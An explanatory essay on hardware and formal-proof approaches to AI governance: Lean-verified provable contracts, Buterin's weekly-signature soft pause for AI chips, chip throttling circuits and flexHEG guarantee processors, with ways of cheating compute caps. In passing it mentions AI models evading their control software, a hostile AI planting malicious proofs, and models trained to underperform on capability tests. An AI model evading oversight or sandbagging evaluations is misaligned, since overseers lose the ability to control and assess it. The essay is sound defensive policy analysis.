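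Progress in mathematics has been just as fast, mostly in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI wrote its September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, fully in Lean (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). The start-up Axiom Math used AI agents to translate about 7,654 pages of existing mathematics into about 16 million lines of checked code, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.

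Proof checkers can have bugs. Lean has had some, so programmers have written its core checker in several languages, because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. To check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Lean's community also used two checkers that have been proved unable to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The community ran its checks on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code. A synthesiser would need the same precaution, because a hostile AI might be writing its proofs.

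Producing proofs is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was in 2023. According to the Lean project's website, Amazon's cloud business already uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access which data or service. But programmers can define the accounts and files in Cedar's rules exactly, which is harder to do for physical things like viruses and drones.

### Stating what "safe" means

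Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the claim stated in a file, but not that this is the claim people meant, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out. This was easy to check for the Riemann Hypothesis because Lean's shared mathematics library already contained a statement of it, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The same check would not work for harmless DNA, because no library contains an agreed formal definition of it.

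Whoever supplies a proof must not also choose the definitions. A Lean tool called Comparator checks an untrusted proof against a trusted statement and a list of permitted assumptions. According to Lean Reservoir, Lean's package catalogue, if the statement leaves a definition for the prover to fill in, someone must check that definition separately. In its example, the prover must supply a number called "large" and prove that it is greater than 37. The number 38 would pass, even if no one considers it large. An AI company that could define "low risk" in its own proof could likewise choose a definition that is easy to satisfy.

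Misinformation is hard even to define. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critique of using mathematical proof to guarantee that AI is safe, Dickson (2024) points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. A rule against false images would allow that photograph, and enforcing a rule against misleading images would require predicting what viewers will believe.

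Tegmark and Omohundro reply that simpler rules would already prevent a lot of harm. For example, it is easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Legal rules can also be precise enough to state formally, and Mehta mentions that French researchers used formal verification to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. In the reference training run, the software could carry a short proof that each of the 50,000 chips will stop after 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The proof would enforce a compute limit, but it wouldn't show whether the trained model was dangerous.

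A simple rule can also be correct but useless. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that the lock opened only for the correct code would have been valid, but it would not have stopped someone from guessing the code.

It is especially hard to prove that a program won't harm other people's systems. A programmer in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepts that proofs could show that software does what its author wants. But a series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, and the program's author would have to know about the bug to prove that the program will never send those requests. The author could instead ban all contact with outside computers and prove that the program obeys the ban. That might have kept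 OpenAI's test agents away from Hugging Face in July 2026, but it would also prevent an agent from booking a flight or answering an email.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental as well as practical. For example, Young shows that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This is a limited problem for provable contracts because it concerns the worst cases. Omohundro wants engineers to choose designs that are easy to verify. A gatekeeper can also refuse any action that nobody has proved safe, though it will then refuse some harmless actions too.

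### Matching the proof to the physical world

Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures caused by software bugs in NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. The proof did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect code would still leave the other 80 percent.

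Biology is much further from exact modelling than spaceflight. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict what a new virus will do is to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimates that a proof of this kind would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

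Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's post that a synthesiser wouldn't need to simulate people. It would make only sequences that a governing body had signed as safe, and the signatures would come from a secure government database or a committee that reviews new research. The proof would show that the machine cannot make anything without a signature. Another commenter complained that Dickson was attacking a more ambitious proposal than the one actually made. That is a little unfair to Dickson, since the 2023 paper did describe biochemical design systems that produce only designs "provably safe for humans".

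Omohundro's modest version is much more practical, but its proof establishes less. A committee still decides whether a sequence is safe, and its members can be mistaken or take bribes. The hardware prevents anyone from bypassing their decision, so the scheme is close to an ordinary licence, enforced by hardware instead of an inspector.

Omohundro also disputes the idea that predicting a physical system always requires a simulation. His example is a weight on a spring, which obeys

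m × d²x/dt² = −kx

where m is the weight's mass, x its distance from rest and k the stiffness of the spring. If v is its speed, the total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² stays constant. Since ½mv² can't be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). A few lines of algebra therefore set a limit for all future time, without anyone calculating where the weight will be at any moment. Critics in the same discussion doubt that such shortcuts exist for a large neural network.

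Aircraft collision avoidance is an intermediate case between the spring and the virus. Researchers formally verified part of ACAS X, a system that the US aviation regulator has since adopted. One commenter notes that the proof assumed planes respond correctly to commands and have no mechanical faults. The work is good evidence that proofs can help with well-understood machines in a controlled setting, but weaker evidence that they can help against an intelligent opponent, who would look for ways to make the assumptions false.

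Bridge design has the same problem. Omohundro points out that engineers' design rules produce bridges that stand for centuries, and that software could prove a new design follows those rules. A critic replies that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could look for a flaw the rules overlook, and the proof of compliance would still be valid. Omohundro agrees that today's engineering rules would not withstand powerful AI opponents. He wants new rules that cover every attack available to a defined class of attacker, so somebody must first define that class correctly.

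A valid proof can also describe the wrong machine. Dickson asks how a laboratory would know that the synthesiser on its bench exactly matches the one in the proof. The worry is realistic, since Tegmark and Omohundro themselves describe an attack in which a hidden capacitor on a chip charges whenever a rare instruction runs, and eventually opens a back door. They would respond with protected factories, tamper sensors and a record of each part's history. Dickson expects users to need continuous physical inspections as well. He is probably right about AI chips worth attacking, because someone has to check the factory and the sensors too.

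*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that a proof based on current physics might fail when physicists revise their theories. This seems a smaller danger. Omohundro answers that known physics predicts every experiment at everyday energies very accurately, and that an attacker is much more likely to exploit an engineer's approximation than an error in quantum theory.

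The subtitle of Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every possible model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find that way. But the theorem applies to a mathematical description of a machine. If the description leaves something out, the real machine may lack a property that was proved, or have one that nobody can prove. Proof is still valuable because it removes a class of weaknesses, even if it can't guarantee safety on its own.

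### Making manufacturers take part

A laboratory could avoid all these checks by buying a synthesiser without them. Omohundro notes that such machines cost only a few thousand dollars. The 2023 paper therefore relies on the law, under which makers of sufficiently powerful hardware "would be mandated" to ensure that it runs only code with a proof of compliance. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires drug companies to show that a medicine meets safety standards before selling it. Society would agree on the standards for AI, and the hardware would enforce them automatically.

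This would move the legal duty from thousands of AI users to a few chip makers, which are easier to supervise. It would not affect hardware that people already own or small models that run on cheap computers. Omohundro points out that one of Meta's Llama models can run on a $90 Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card.

For that reason, Omohundro puts much of his effort into protecting what AI might attack, such as power grids and biological laboratories. Replacing their control systems would be a vast project, and he expects society to begin only after large AI-powered attacks. He also accepts that an AI hidden outside the protected infrastructure could be a huge problem. His long-term plan requires every AI to run on one proven system, which no group of volunteers could bring about.

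In the later essay, Omohundro also wants governments involved after the rules are in place. He suggests that organisations such as NIST, the US standards agency, could write shared contracts for computer security, and argues that provable contracts must be integrated with contract law. Contracts that rely on sensors have the same weakness as smart contracts that rely on oracles. For example, a vaccine supplier could collect payment by leaving the temperature sensor in a refrigerator and the vaccines in a hot van, and the buyer would need a court to recover the money.

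A system that relies on the state is only as trustworthy as the state that controls it. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that no amount of technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence captures its national government. The company could then have the government require the company's preferred rule in every new chip, and the hardware would enforce that rule as strictly as a good one.

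## Buterin's soft pause: AI chips that need weekly signatures

In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin proposed a soft pause for AI chips, which would be built in advance and used only in an emergency. Once a week, each chip would check whether three international bodies had all signed permission for AI chips to keep running, and it would stop if any signature was missing. This lock is much simpler than one that requires a chip to check a proof before running each program.

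### Defensive acceleration

The proposal grew out of d/acc ("decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration"), which Buterin introduced in late 2023. d/acc aims to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. A pocket device that detects a new virus in the air would qualify. A system that records everyone's movements might also stop an epidemic, but it would not qualify because it would give enormous power to whoever ran it. Buterin links defence with decentralization because he thinks free societies do well when defence is easy, and that people tend to end up ruled by the strongest when attack is easy.

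The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there isn't time to build all these defences, so someone also has to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin's answer is the soft pause, which would cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. He argues that a year of emergency effort can achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

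### Three signatures a week

Buterin describes the lock in a few sentences. A working version might go like this:

1. Chip makers build trusted hardware into every new industrial AI chip. It holds the public keys of three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. Consumer chips have no lock.
2. Every week, each body signs a short message such as "AI chips may run in week 14 of 2030". Because the message includes the week, nobody can reuse an old signature.
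3. The bodies publish their signatures, and data centres pass them on to their chips.
4. The trusted hardware checks all three signatures and lets the chip run for another week. If it has only two, the chip stops when the current week ends.

The message doesn't include a serial number, customer or country, so the same three signatures work on every locked chip in the world. This makes exemptions hard. A government could write an exception for its army into a law ordering data centres to shut down. But if the bodies stopped signing under Buterin's scheme, the army would need that week's three signatures to keep its chips running, and anyone who obtained a copy could restart their own chips too.

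The bodies could still sign in secret and give the signatures only to the army. To prevent this, Buterin suggests that chips could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures are on a public blockchain, where everyone can copy them. A chip can't store a whole blockchain, so it would check the short proof instead. It would also have to detect a private imitation of the blockchain, for example by checking that enough of the real network's members had approved the entry.

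Buterin would rely on random inspections to catch an army that ordered chips without the lock, but armies rarely let foreign inspectors examine their computers. The scheme therefore makes it hard to exempt an army that uses ordinary commercial chips, but much easier to exempt one with its own chip supply.

The bodies also couldn't spare a hospital without restarting every AI laboratory, so hospitals would need backups on unlocked hardware.

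### What a 90 or 99 percent cut would do

The 90 to 99 percent reduction applies to the world's total compute. A locked chip would stop completely, and the remaining 1 to 10 percent would come from laptops and other hardware outside the scheme. If the reference training run used locked chips, it would halt at once and resume from its last saved copy when the bodies signed again.

A developer who lost most of its chips but kept a few unlocked ones could continue slowly:

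58 days ÷ 0.10 = 580 days

58 days ÷ 0.01 = 5,800 days, or about 16 years

With a tenth of its compute, the developer could still finish the run during a two-year pause, but with a hundredth it would complete about an eighth.

The location of the remaining compute also matters. One percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025 equalled about 160,000 H100s, more than three times the reference cluster. If those chips were all in one country's data centres, they could finish the reference run in 18 days. The same compute spread over millions of laptops would be far harder to use for one training run, because the laptops would spend most of their time exchanging data over slow connections. A 99 percent cut could therefore fail if the remaining 1 percent was concentrated in one country's data centres.

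A pause could also start almost seven days late, because chips already signed for the week would keep running after a body refused to sign again. In a week, the reference cluster performs about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 12 percent of its run and more than the EU's threshold for a whole model.

### Accidental stops

Requiring all three signatures also means that one body can stop the world's AI chips by mistake. Suppose each body independently misses a given week with a probability of 0.1 percent, because of a power cut or a lost key, for example. Three bodies signing for 52 weeks have to produce 156 signatures:

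Chance that none is missing: 0.999^156 = 0.856

Chance of at least one accidental stop: 1 − 0.856 = 0.144, or about 14 percent a year

That is about one accidental worldwide shutdown every seven years. If any two signatures were enough, two bodies would have to miss the same week:

Chance in one week: about 3 × 0.001² = 0.000003

Chance in a year: about 52 × 0.000003 = 0.00016, or about 0.02 percent

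But if only two of the three signatures were required, two bodies would have to refuse before a pause could begin. Suppose that in a real emergency each body, under heavy pressure to keep signing, has only a 20 percent chance of refusing. With three signatures required, the chance of a pause is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. With two required, it falls to about 10 percent.

A week's grace might be a better solution. If chips stopped only after two weeks in a row without a full set of signatures, the chance of an accidental stop would be about 0.05 percent a year. A single body could still start a pause, but it would begin a week later. All these figures assume that the bodies fail independently, but a war or a large cyberattack could keep several of them from signing for weeks.

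### Chips that slow down by degrees

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026) describes a way to slow a chip down, which allows finer control than a lock that can only stop it. Ma and Forzani were mainly worried about an AI model that gets around the software meant to control it, so they put the controls in circuits that no software can reach.

An AI chip can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies it with numbers. The design restricts this supply in four ways and leaves the calculating circuits alone. The first control shrinks the cache, a fast memory shared by the whole chip. The second delays requests to the cache, and the third limits how often it replies. The fourth limits how many sections of the small memory inside each processor core the chip can use at once.

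Ma and Forzani tested the controls on a detailed simulation of Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. The simulated chip ran the main calculations of three language models, including DeepSeek-V3. A language model first reads the user's whole prompt and then writes its answer one piece at a time, and the two stages use memory differently. The table shows how much speed the chip loses when each resource is cut to an eighth, or when the delay is made eight times as long.

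| Control | Speed lost while reading | Speed lost while writing |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer cache delay | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer cache replies | 66% | 19% |
| Less access to core memory | 63% | 17% |

No single control slows both stages by much more than half, so a regulator would need at least two of them. The controls would be cheap to build, since each cache control needs about 5,000 to 11,000 flip-flops (circuits that store a single bit) and the fourth control needs none. The chip settles at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds (the paper's figure of 50 milliseconds appears to be an error).

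The controls also did less harm to other work. Ma and Forzani ran six programs unrelated to language models, from fields such as graphics and scientific computing, and five of them lost far less speed. By contrast, switching off some of the chip's cores slowed almost everything.

If these controls were combined with Buterin's scheme, the weekly message could set a speed instead of just allowing the chip to run, and every chip would still receive the same message. A weather service could then keep most of its computing power during a pause. But an 80 percent loss of speed would slow the reference run only fivefold, from 58 to 290 days, and Buterin wants at least a tenfold slowdown. Some pairs of controls slow the chip more than their separate effects would suggest, although the effects of most pairs overlap. The simulations also covered only finished models. Training involves large calculations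 similar to those for reading a prompt, so shrinking the cache would probably slow it too, but this needs to be tested on a real chip.

### Who appoints the signers

Buterin doesn't name the three bodies or explain who would appoint their leaders. This is a serious gap, because three signatures offer little protection if the same government pays for all three bodies. But a truly independent body could threaten to stop the world's AI chips the following week unless it got, for example, a larger budget or the release of a prisoner.

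Deciding who may replace a key would be just as hard. If a body closed down or lost its key, every locked chip would stop for good unless someone could install a new key. But whoever could replace keys could also replace a body that refused to sign. A two-year wait before a new key took effect would protect a body that refused on purpose, but it would also leave the world's AI chips idle for two years if a body had simply lost its key.

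The signature method may not stay secure for as long as the chips are in use. The Block's *‘Big comms failure’* (2026) reported in December that draft results from Anthropic included a theoretical quantum algorithm for attacking some of the mathematics behind ML-DSA, a US standard for signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. A researcher at EthLabs, a group that works on Ethereum, told the site there was no reason to think anything was broken yet. Anyone who did break the chips' signature method could forge permission and end a pause. The three bodies could reduce this risk by each using a different method, so that a forger would have to break all three.

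Political pressure may be a bigger threat than forgery. Each week without signatures would cost companies and their customers a lot of money, and nobody could show that the pause had prevented a disaster. A body that wanted a pause of one or two years would have to resist this pressure every week. The three-signature rule helps, since companies and governments would have to win over each body that refused to sign.

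### Chips without the lock

When one critic called the plan naive without military enforcement, Buterin agreed that it would be daunting but argued that other kinds of pause would be harder, according to the crypto news site Coinlive. Under his plan, governments would make the crucial decisions before the dangerous period began. A country that wanted to cheat during a pause would have to manufacture new chips, which takes months.

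That reply works only if most existing chips have the lock. Buterin's proposal covers newly made hardware, so every AI chip already in use would keep running. Suppose the world's AI compute triples every year and every new chip has the lock from a certain date. Unlocked chips would still provide 10 percent of the total after about two years and 1 percent after about four. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) describes a camp that thinks AI powerful enough to destroy the world may arrive sooner than that, in less than three years.

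Old chips, which would run without signatures, would also become more valuable. A company or government that feared a pause might pay extra for them and store them. Registering and locating existing chips would help, and Buterin mentions both as simpler ways to carry out a pause.

The soft pause also wouldn't cover new chips made without the lock. No chip company has a commercial reason to add a part that can shut down its customers' machines, so governments would have to require it. A rule that applied to Nvidia and TSMC would cover much of the market, but China's Huawei also designs AI chips, so the United States and China would probably have to require the lock together, perhaps as part of a mutual halt. Buterin accepts a role for the state, since he presents the soft pause as a form of regulation. The state would make companies install the lock, after which it could no longer decide alone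 who may run AI chips.

### A stopgap for a few years

Buterin calls both liability and the soft pause stopgaps. He expects that in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today, and the lock doesn't cover laptops. Ball estimates that a given AI capability becomes ten times cheaper every year, which leads to a similar conclusion. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1,000 after five years.

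At that rate, falling costs would cancel out a 90 percent cut in compute after one year and a 99 percent cut after two. A pause would probably slow the fall, because researchers need compute to test new ideas and some of the savings come from new chips. Buterin also points out that compute matters most in the early versions of a new type of AI, before anyone has learned to build it efficiently. Even so, a soft pause probably couldn't last much longer than the one or two years he has in mind.

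Whether such a short pause is worthwhile depends on how people use it. Buterin would use it to build defences against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and manipulation, the ways he expects a hostile AI to attack. If companies only designed better training methods during the pause, the danger could return all at once when the chips restarted.

### Slower data centre growth

A government can also slow AI down without new chips by limiting the construction of data centres. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed this in December 2025, Buterin preferred to prepare for a 90 to 99 percent cut at a critical moment, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025). Coinlive reported that he said human-level AI would be safer in eight years than in four, in a debate with Guillaume Verdon, founder of the technology company Extropic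 and a leading advocate of accelerating technology.

By November 2026 Buterin had become more favourable to the idea. On 3 November, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and sided against the industry in all but one, according to The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun*. Five days later Buterin wrote that building ever larger data centres more slowly seemed good on balance. He gave three reasons in the post, which Frances (2026) quotes. Better algorithms will let today's data centres do in four years, or sooner, what bigger ones could do in two, so the world wouldn't have to wait long for the benefits. It could use the extra time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological risks. And science would lose much less than a year for each year AI was delayed, because a lack of AI is only one of the things holding research back.

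The first reason also shows that a building slowdown can achieve little. If better algorithms soon make up for the missing data centres, dangerous abilities will arrive after the same short delay as useful ones. Companies can also build elsewhere. According to Coinlive, Buterin has accepted that action against data centres in densely populated areas would not change the timeline much by itself, but he added that any big change needs a first step.

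Slowing data centre construction could still make a later soft pause more effective if it happens before chip makers can include the lock, because every data centre that companies fill before then adds to the stock of unlocked chips. After that, slow construction would make the pause less effective, because locked chips would take longer to outnumber the old ones.

### Against one company taking the lead

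Both kinds of slowdown apply to everyone, but some people who fear superintelligence would rather let a careful company get far ahead. In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander criticised a strategy he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", in which worried employees leave AI companies and warn the public. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander would like a worldwide pause but doubts that one will happen. Alexander therefore wants to protect a fallback called Plan C, which would be weaker if the most safety-minded people and companies stopped.

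In Buterin's summary of Plan C, companies that take safety seriously race to widen their lead over the rest. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before their rivals catch up.

Buterin, who claims only medium confidence in his view, objects with an idea that Alexander himself popularized, that some weapons are stronger in the right hands. A good argument helps people who are right more than people who are wrong, whereas a punch hurts just as much whoever throws it. Buterin thinks a race for superintelligence is like the punch, since any group that believes in its own good intentions can justify joining. He had made a similar objection in January 2025 to the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to win a decisive lead and then force limits on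 China. Buterin preferred to limit everyone equally.

His essay also questions whether Plan C would work. If several companies adopted it, each might see the others as a threat and race against them too, as EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports. The winner would decide who shared in the benefits. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that Buterin doubts national schemes for sharing the wealth would give people in other countries any legal claim to it.

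Buterin is probably right about the race, because only one group can hold a decisive lead. But Alexander's worry remains that if the careful companies stop and a careless one doesn't, the careless one will win the race. A working soft pause would solve this by stopping them all at once. People who share Alexander's worry will still want a fallback until governments require the lock and locked chips replace the old ones.

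Buterin supports open-weight models, which anyone can download, but they make a pause harder to enforce. During a pause, anyone with a suitable unlocked computer could keep running a model they had already downloaded, including for an attack. Buterin values these models because they stop a few companies from controlling the best defensive tools.

EconoTimes reports that Buterin suggests a "transparent sandbox" for models that developers don't publish. Several countries would each physically hold part of a model's weights, so that no single organisation had the complete set. Any one of them could stop the model from running by withholding its part, much as one body could stop the chips by withholding its signature.

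## FlexHEG: a programmable guarantee processor beside each AI chip

Buterin's lock can only let every AI chip run or stop them all. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put a small programmable processor beside each chip, where it could enforce a narrower rule, such as a ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP without a licence. The computer scientist David Dalrymple came up with the idea. Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple (2025) develop it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of a three-part report for ARIA, a British government research agency.

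The report addresses a problem between rival states. Each might accept limits on its AI if it could check that the other was obeying them too. But neither wants foreign inspectors studying its models, and there is no third party both would trust to do it. FlexHEG would have the chips do the checking. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, had already argued that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can assure everyone that no serious attempt to break them would succeed.

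### The processor and its enclosure

The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre. It can read the data and instructions that pass in and out, and some of what happens inside the chip. It can also encrypt whatever leaves, so that only a chosen recipient can read it, and sign statements about the work the chip has done. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour a version in which data travelling between servers must pass through the guarantee processor. This reduces inspectors' need to trust, or even understand, the inner workings of the AI chip.

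A sealed enclosure surrounds the two processors and the chip's memory. As in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, the device erases its secret keys if it detects tampering. It could also ruin the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

The guarantee processor's design would be public, and inspectors could scan randomly chosen devices to check that they matched it. Nvidia wouldn't have to publish the design of its AI chips, because the guarantee processor is a separate and much simpler part.

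In *flexHEG*, a February 2025 talk, Dalrymple divides control of the device between its owner and a governing authority. The owner should be able to rely on the device never to reveal or corrupt their data, whatever updates come later, and the authority should be able to rely on it to block forbidden computations, whatever the owner tries. The authority's only power is to block computations, and it may do so only under published rules.

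### One training run under a cap

Suppose the rule is that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without a licence. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to count operations across a whole cluster, and in the reference training run it would work like this:

1. The developer switches all 50,000 chips off and on again, which clears any leftover data. Each guarantee processor starts a new session with its count at zero.
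2. As training proceeds, each guarantee processor counts the operations of its own chip. It can use counters built into the chip, the instructions the chip receives or the power it draws. Comparing several of these makes a false count harder to produce.
3. Whenever a chip sends results to another, its guarantee processor attaches a log of every chip that contributed to them and how many operations each has done. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log, and keeps the higher figure for chips already listed.
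4. Before each new operation, the guarantee processor adds up the log. If the operation would take the total past 10^26, it blocks it. The cluster performs about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so this would happen on day 58.
5. If the developer stops in time and exports the model, the guarantee processors sign a certificate that training used no more than 10^26 FLOP. The certificate doesn't have to reveal the exact number, the training data or the design of the model.

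The log lists chips separately to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, the first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000 operations. Each entry takes 28 bytes, so the log for the whole cluster would be about 1.4 megabytes, which is tiny compared with the gigabytes AI chips normally exchange.

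A developer could try to cheat by stopping just below the cap, saving the half-trained model, and disguising it as training data to load it into a new session. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor fingerprint all incoming data and accept large amounts only if an auditor has approved them or the fingerprint is at least three months old. A public blockchain could prove the fingerprint's age. A developer who wanted to reach 10^27 FLOP this way would need ten sessions and at least 30 months.

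That delay probably makes the trick pointless. If compute needs fall tenfold a year, as costs do in Ball's estimate, a developer could legally reach the same capability in a single run after twelve months. The cap would therefore need regular tightening, which is one reason to make the rules updatable.

Other forms of cheating are harder to stop. A developer could build one large system out of several smaller models, each trained separately and below the cap. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, and suggest setting the cap low enough to account for this workaround. The guarantee processor also can't detect how people use a chip's output. If an AI searches a hospital's software for weaknesses, the calculation looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

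The guarantee processor could enforce rules about a model's abilities as well as its size. For example, it could test the model for dangerous skills at regular intervals and stop training if the score was too high. But a developer could train the model to do badly on the test, and Petrie and colleagues consider this a very difficult open problem.

Rules could also apply to a model after training. The guarantee processors could encrypt its weights so that it runs only on approved flexHEG devices with its safeguards switched on. Dalrymple points out that this would let one country share a powerful model with another. The second country could run the model on its own chips but not retrain it, and the first could not later take it away, whereas the provider of an ordinary AI service can cut off a customer at any time.

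### New rules by several signatures

A phone installs a system update only if the manufacturer has signed it. FlexHEG would check updates the same way but require signatures from several parties, for example five out of seven governments. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes. Moving the compute cap within an agreed range might take four signatures, and replacing the whole program might take six.

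Owners would have little reason to install an update that restricted them. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that the guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless the owner installs a current version regularly, perhaps every three months. Dalrymple wants updates to be possible about every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. In the reference cluster, the difference is large:

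Three months: 7.8 × 10^6 seconds × 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second = about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

Ten minutes: 600 seconds × 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

A developer could finish the entire reference run before a new rule took effect if updates came every three months, but only about a hundredth of one percent of it if they came every ten minutes. However, if chips stopped whenever an update failed to arrive, a brief network fault could shut down a data centre. Dalrymple would broadcast the rules to chips over a one-way link, which carries data in but not out. Such a link would also suit a laboratory that keeps a risky model off the internet.

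Dalrymple compares the update mechanism to a smart contract because a program determines whether a change is valid. The rules for approving updates could also be changed, so one government could start the scheme and add others later without making new chips. An update could also permanently rule out certain future updates. For instance, the signers might promise that no chip will ever have to report what its owner is computing, and the chip would reject any later update that broke that promise.

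Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could do this. Someone would have to define "report" or "backdoor" in a formal language precisely enough for a chip to apply the definition, and provable contracts face the same difficulty with "safe". The promise would also depend on a bottom layer of code that nobody could update, so its programmers would have to get it right the first time. Even if it worked, nothing would oblige the signers to limit their own power.

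### Operating licences and kill switches

The idea of controlling chips through expiring permissions is older than flexHEG. Petrie and colleagues take the term "operating licence" from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report by Aarne and two co-authors for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. *Application Announcement* (2024), a call for flexHEG research from the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund, also refers applicants to reports from CNAS and the research organisation RAND as examples of the wider approach.

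An operating licence can cover everything a chip does or only a particular task. Like the offline licences that O'Gara and colleagues describe, it has to expire, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a "stop" message. If a single government issues the licences, and a chip can do nothing without one, that government has a kill switch for each chip. It could turn off a foreign company's data centre during a trade dispute without giving a reason.

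In Dalrymple's version, by contrast, the rules are public and generally the same for everyone, so the signers can't quietly single out one company. Changing the rules takes a quorum. Nobody can set off the self-destruct mechanism remotely, because Petrie and colleagues keep it separate from the guarantee processor.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest a "baseline ruleset" that would apply when a licence or an update lapsed. It might let small clusters keep running, along with programs the signers had approved in advance. A hospital could then keep using an approved diagnostic model after its licence expired, which answers the main objection to ordinary offline licensing. But nobody could reliably fix a loophole in the baseline, because owners who benefited from it would refuse the update.

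But most of these protections depend on how the device is configured. If the list of signers contains only one government and every task requires a licence, the device becomes a kill switch. An owner can read the list before buying the chip but can't prevent the signers from changing it later.

For this reason, Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to protect owners would probably be to leave out forced updates and use flexHEG mainly to verify what chips have done. Owners would produce signed evidence, and governments would deal with anyone who broke the rules or refused to provide it. This is much safer for owners, but it gives up most of the advantage over ordinary law, because the chip would no longer prevent a forbidden training run. As a compromise, owners could lock their own chips into a rule for, say, a year. Two rival countries could each do this on condition that the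 other did the same.

### Four versions, from software to new chips

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add the guarantee processor's functions to AI hardware.

| Version | What changes | Protection | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Servers run checking programs on existing trusted hardware | Can prove past use but can't stop an owner from running other software | Soonest |
| Firmware | Manufacturers update the code built into existing parts | Can block uses, but relies on defences the parts already have | About 2 to 4 years |
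| Retrofit | Engineers add a new part and an enclosure to existing servers | Stronger, though easier to disconnect than a built-in part | About 2 to 4 years |
| Integrated | Chip makers build the guarantee processor into new AI chips | Strongest | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

The two middle estimates assume that the new code or parts fit easily into existing servers. The last estimate is the sum of one to four years to change the leading chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones in frontier AI development.

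Petrie and Aarne recommend that outside engineers replace the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. The card already handles the data that travels between servers, and Amazon installs its own cards. Data centre owners would still have to agree to the replacement.

FlexHEG's designers want it to add no more than 1 or 2 percent to the cost of a data centre, or 5 percent if regulations require it. They think 20 percent might be acceptable with strong political backing. Encryption alone could use up part of this budget. They estimate that it would take computing power equal to about 0.5 percent of an H100's for traffic to the wider network, about 3 percent for the fast links between chips, and about 11 percent for all traffic to the chip's memory. A guarantee processor at the network card therefore needs much less computing power than one that protects the memory,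 but it can monitor less of what the chip does.

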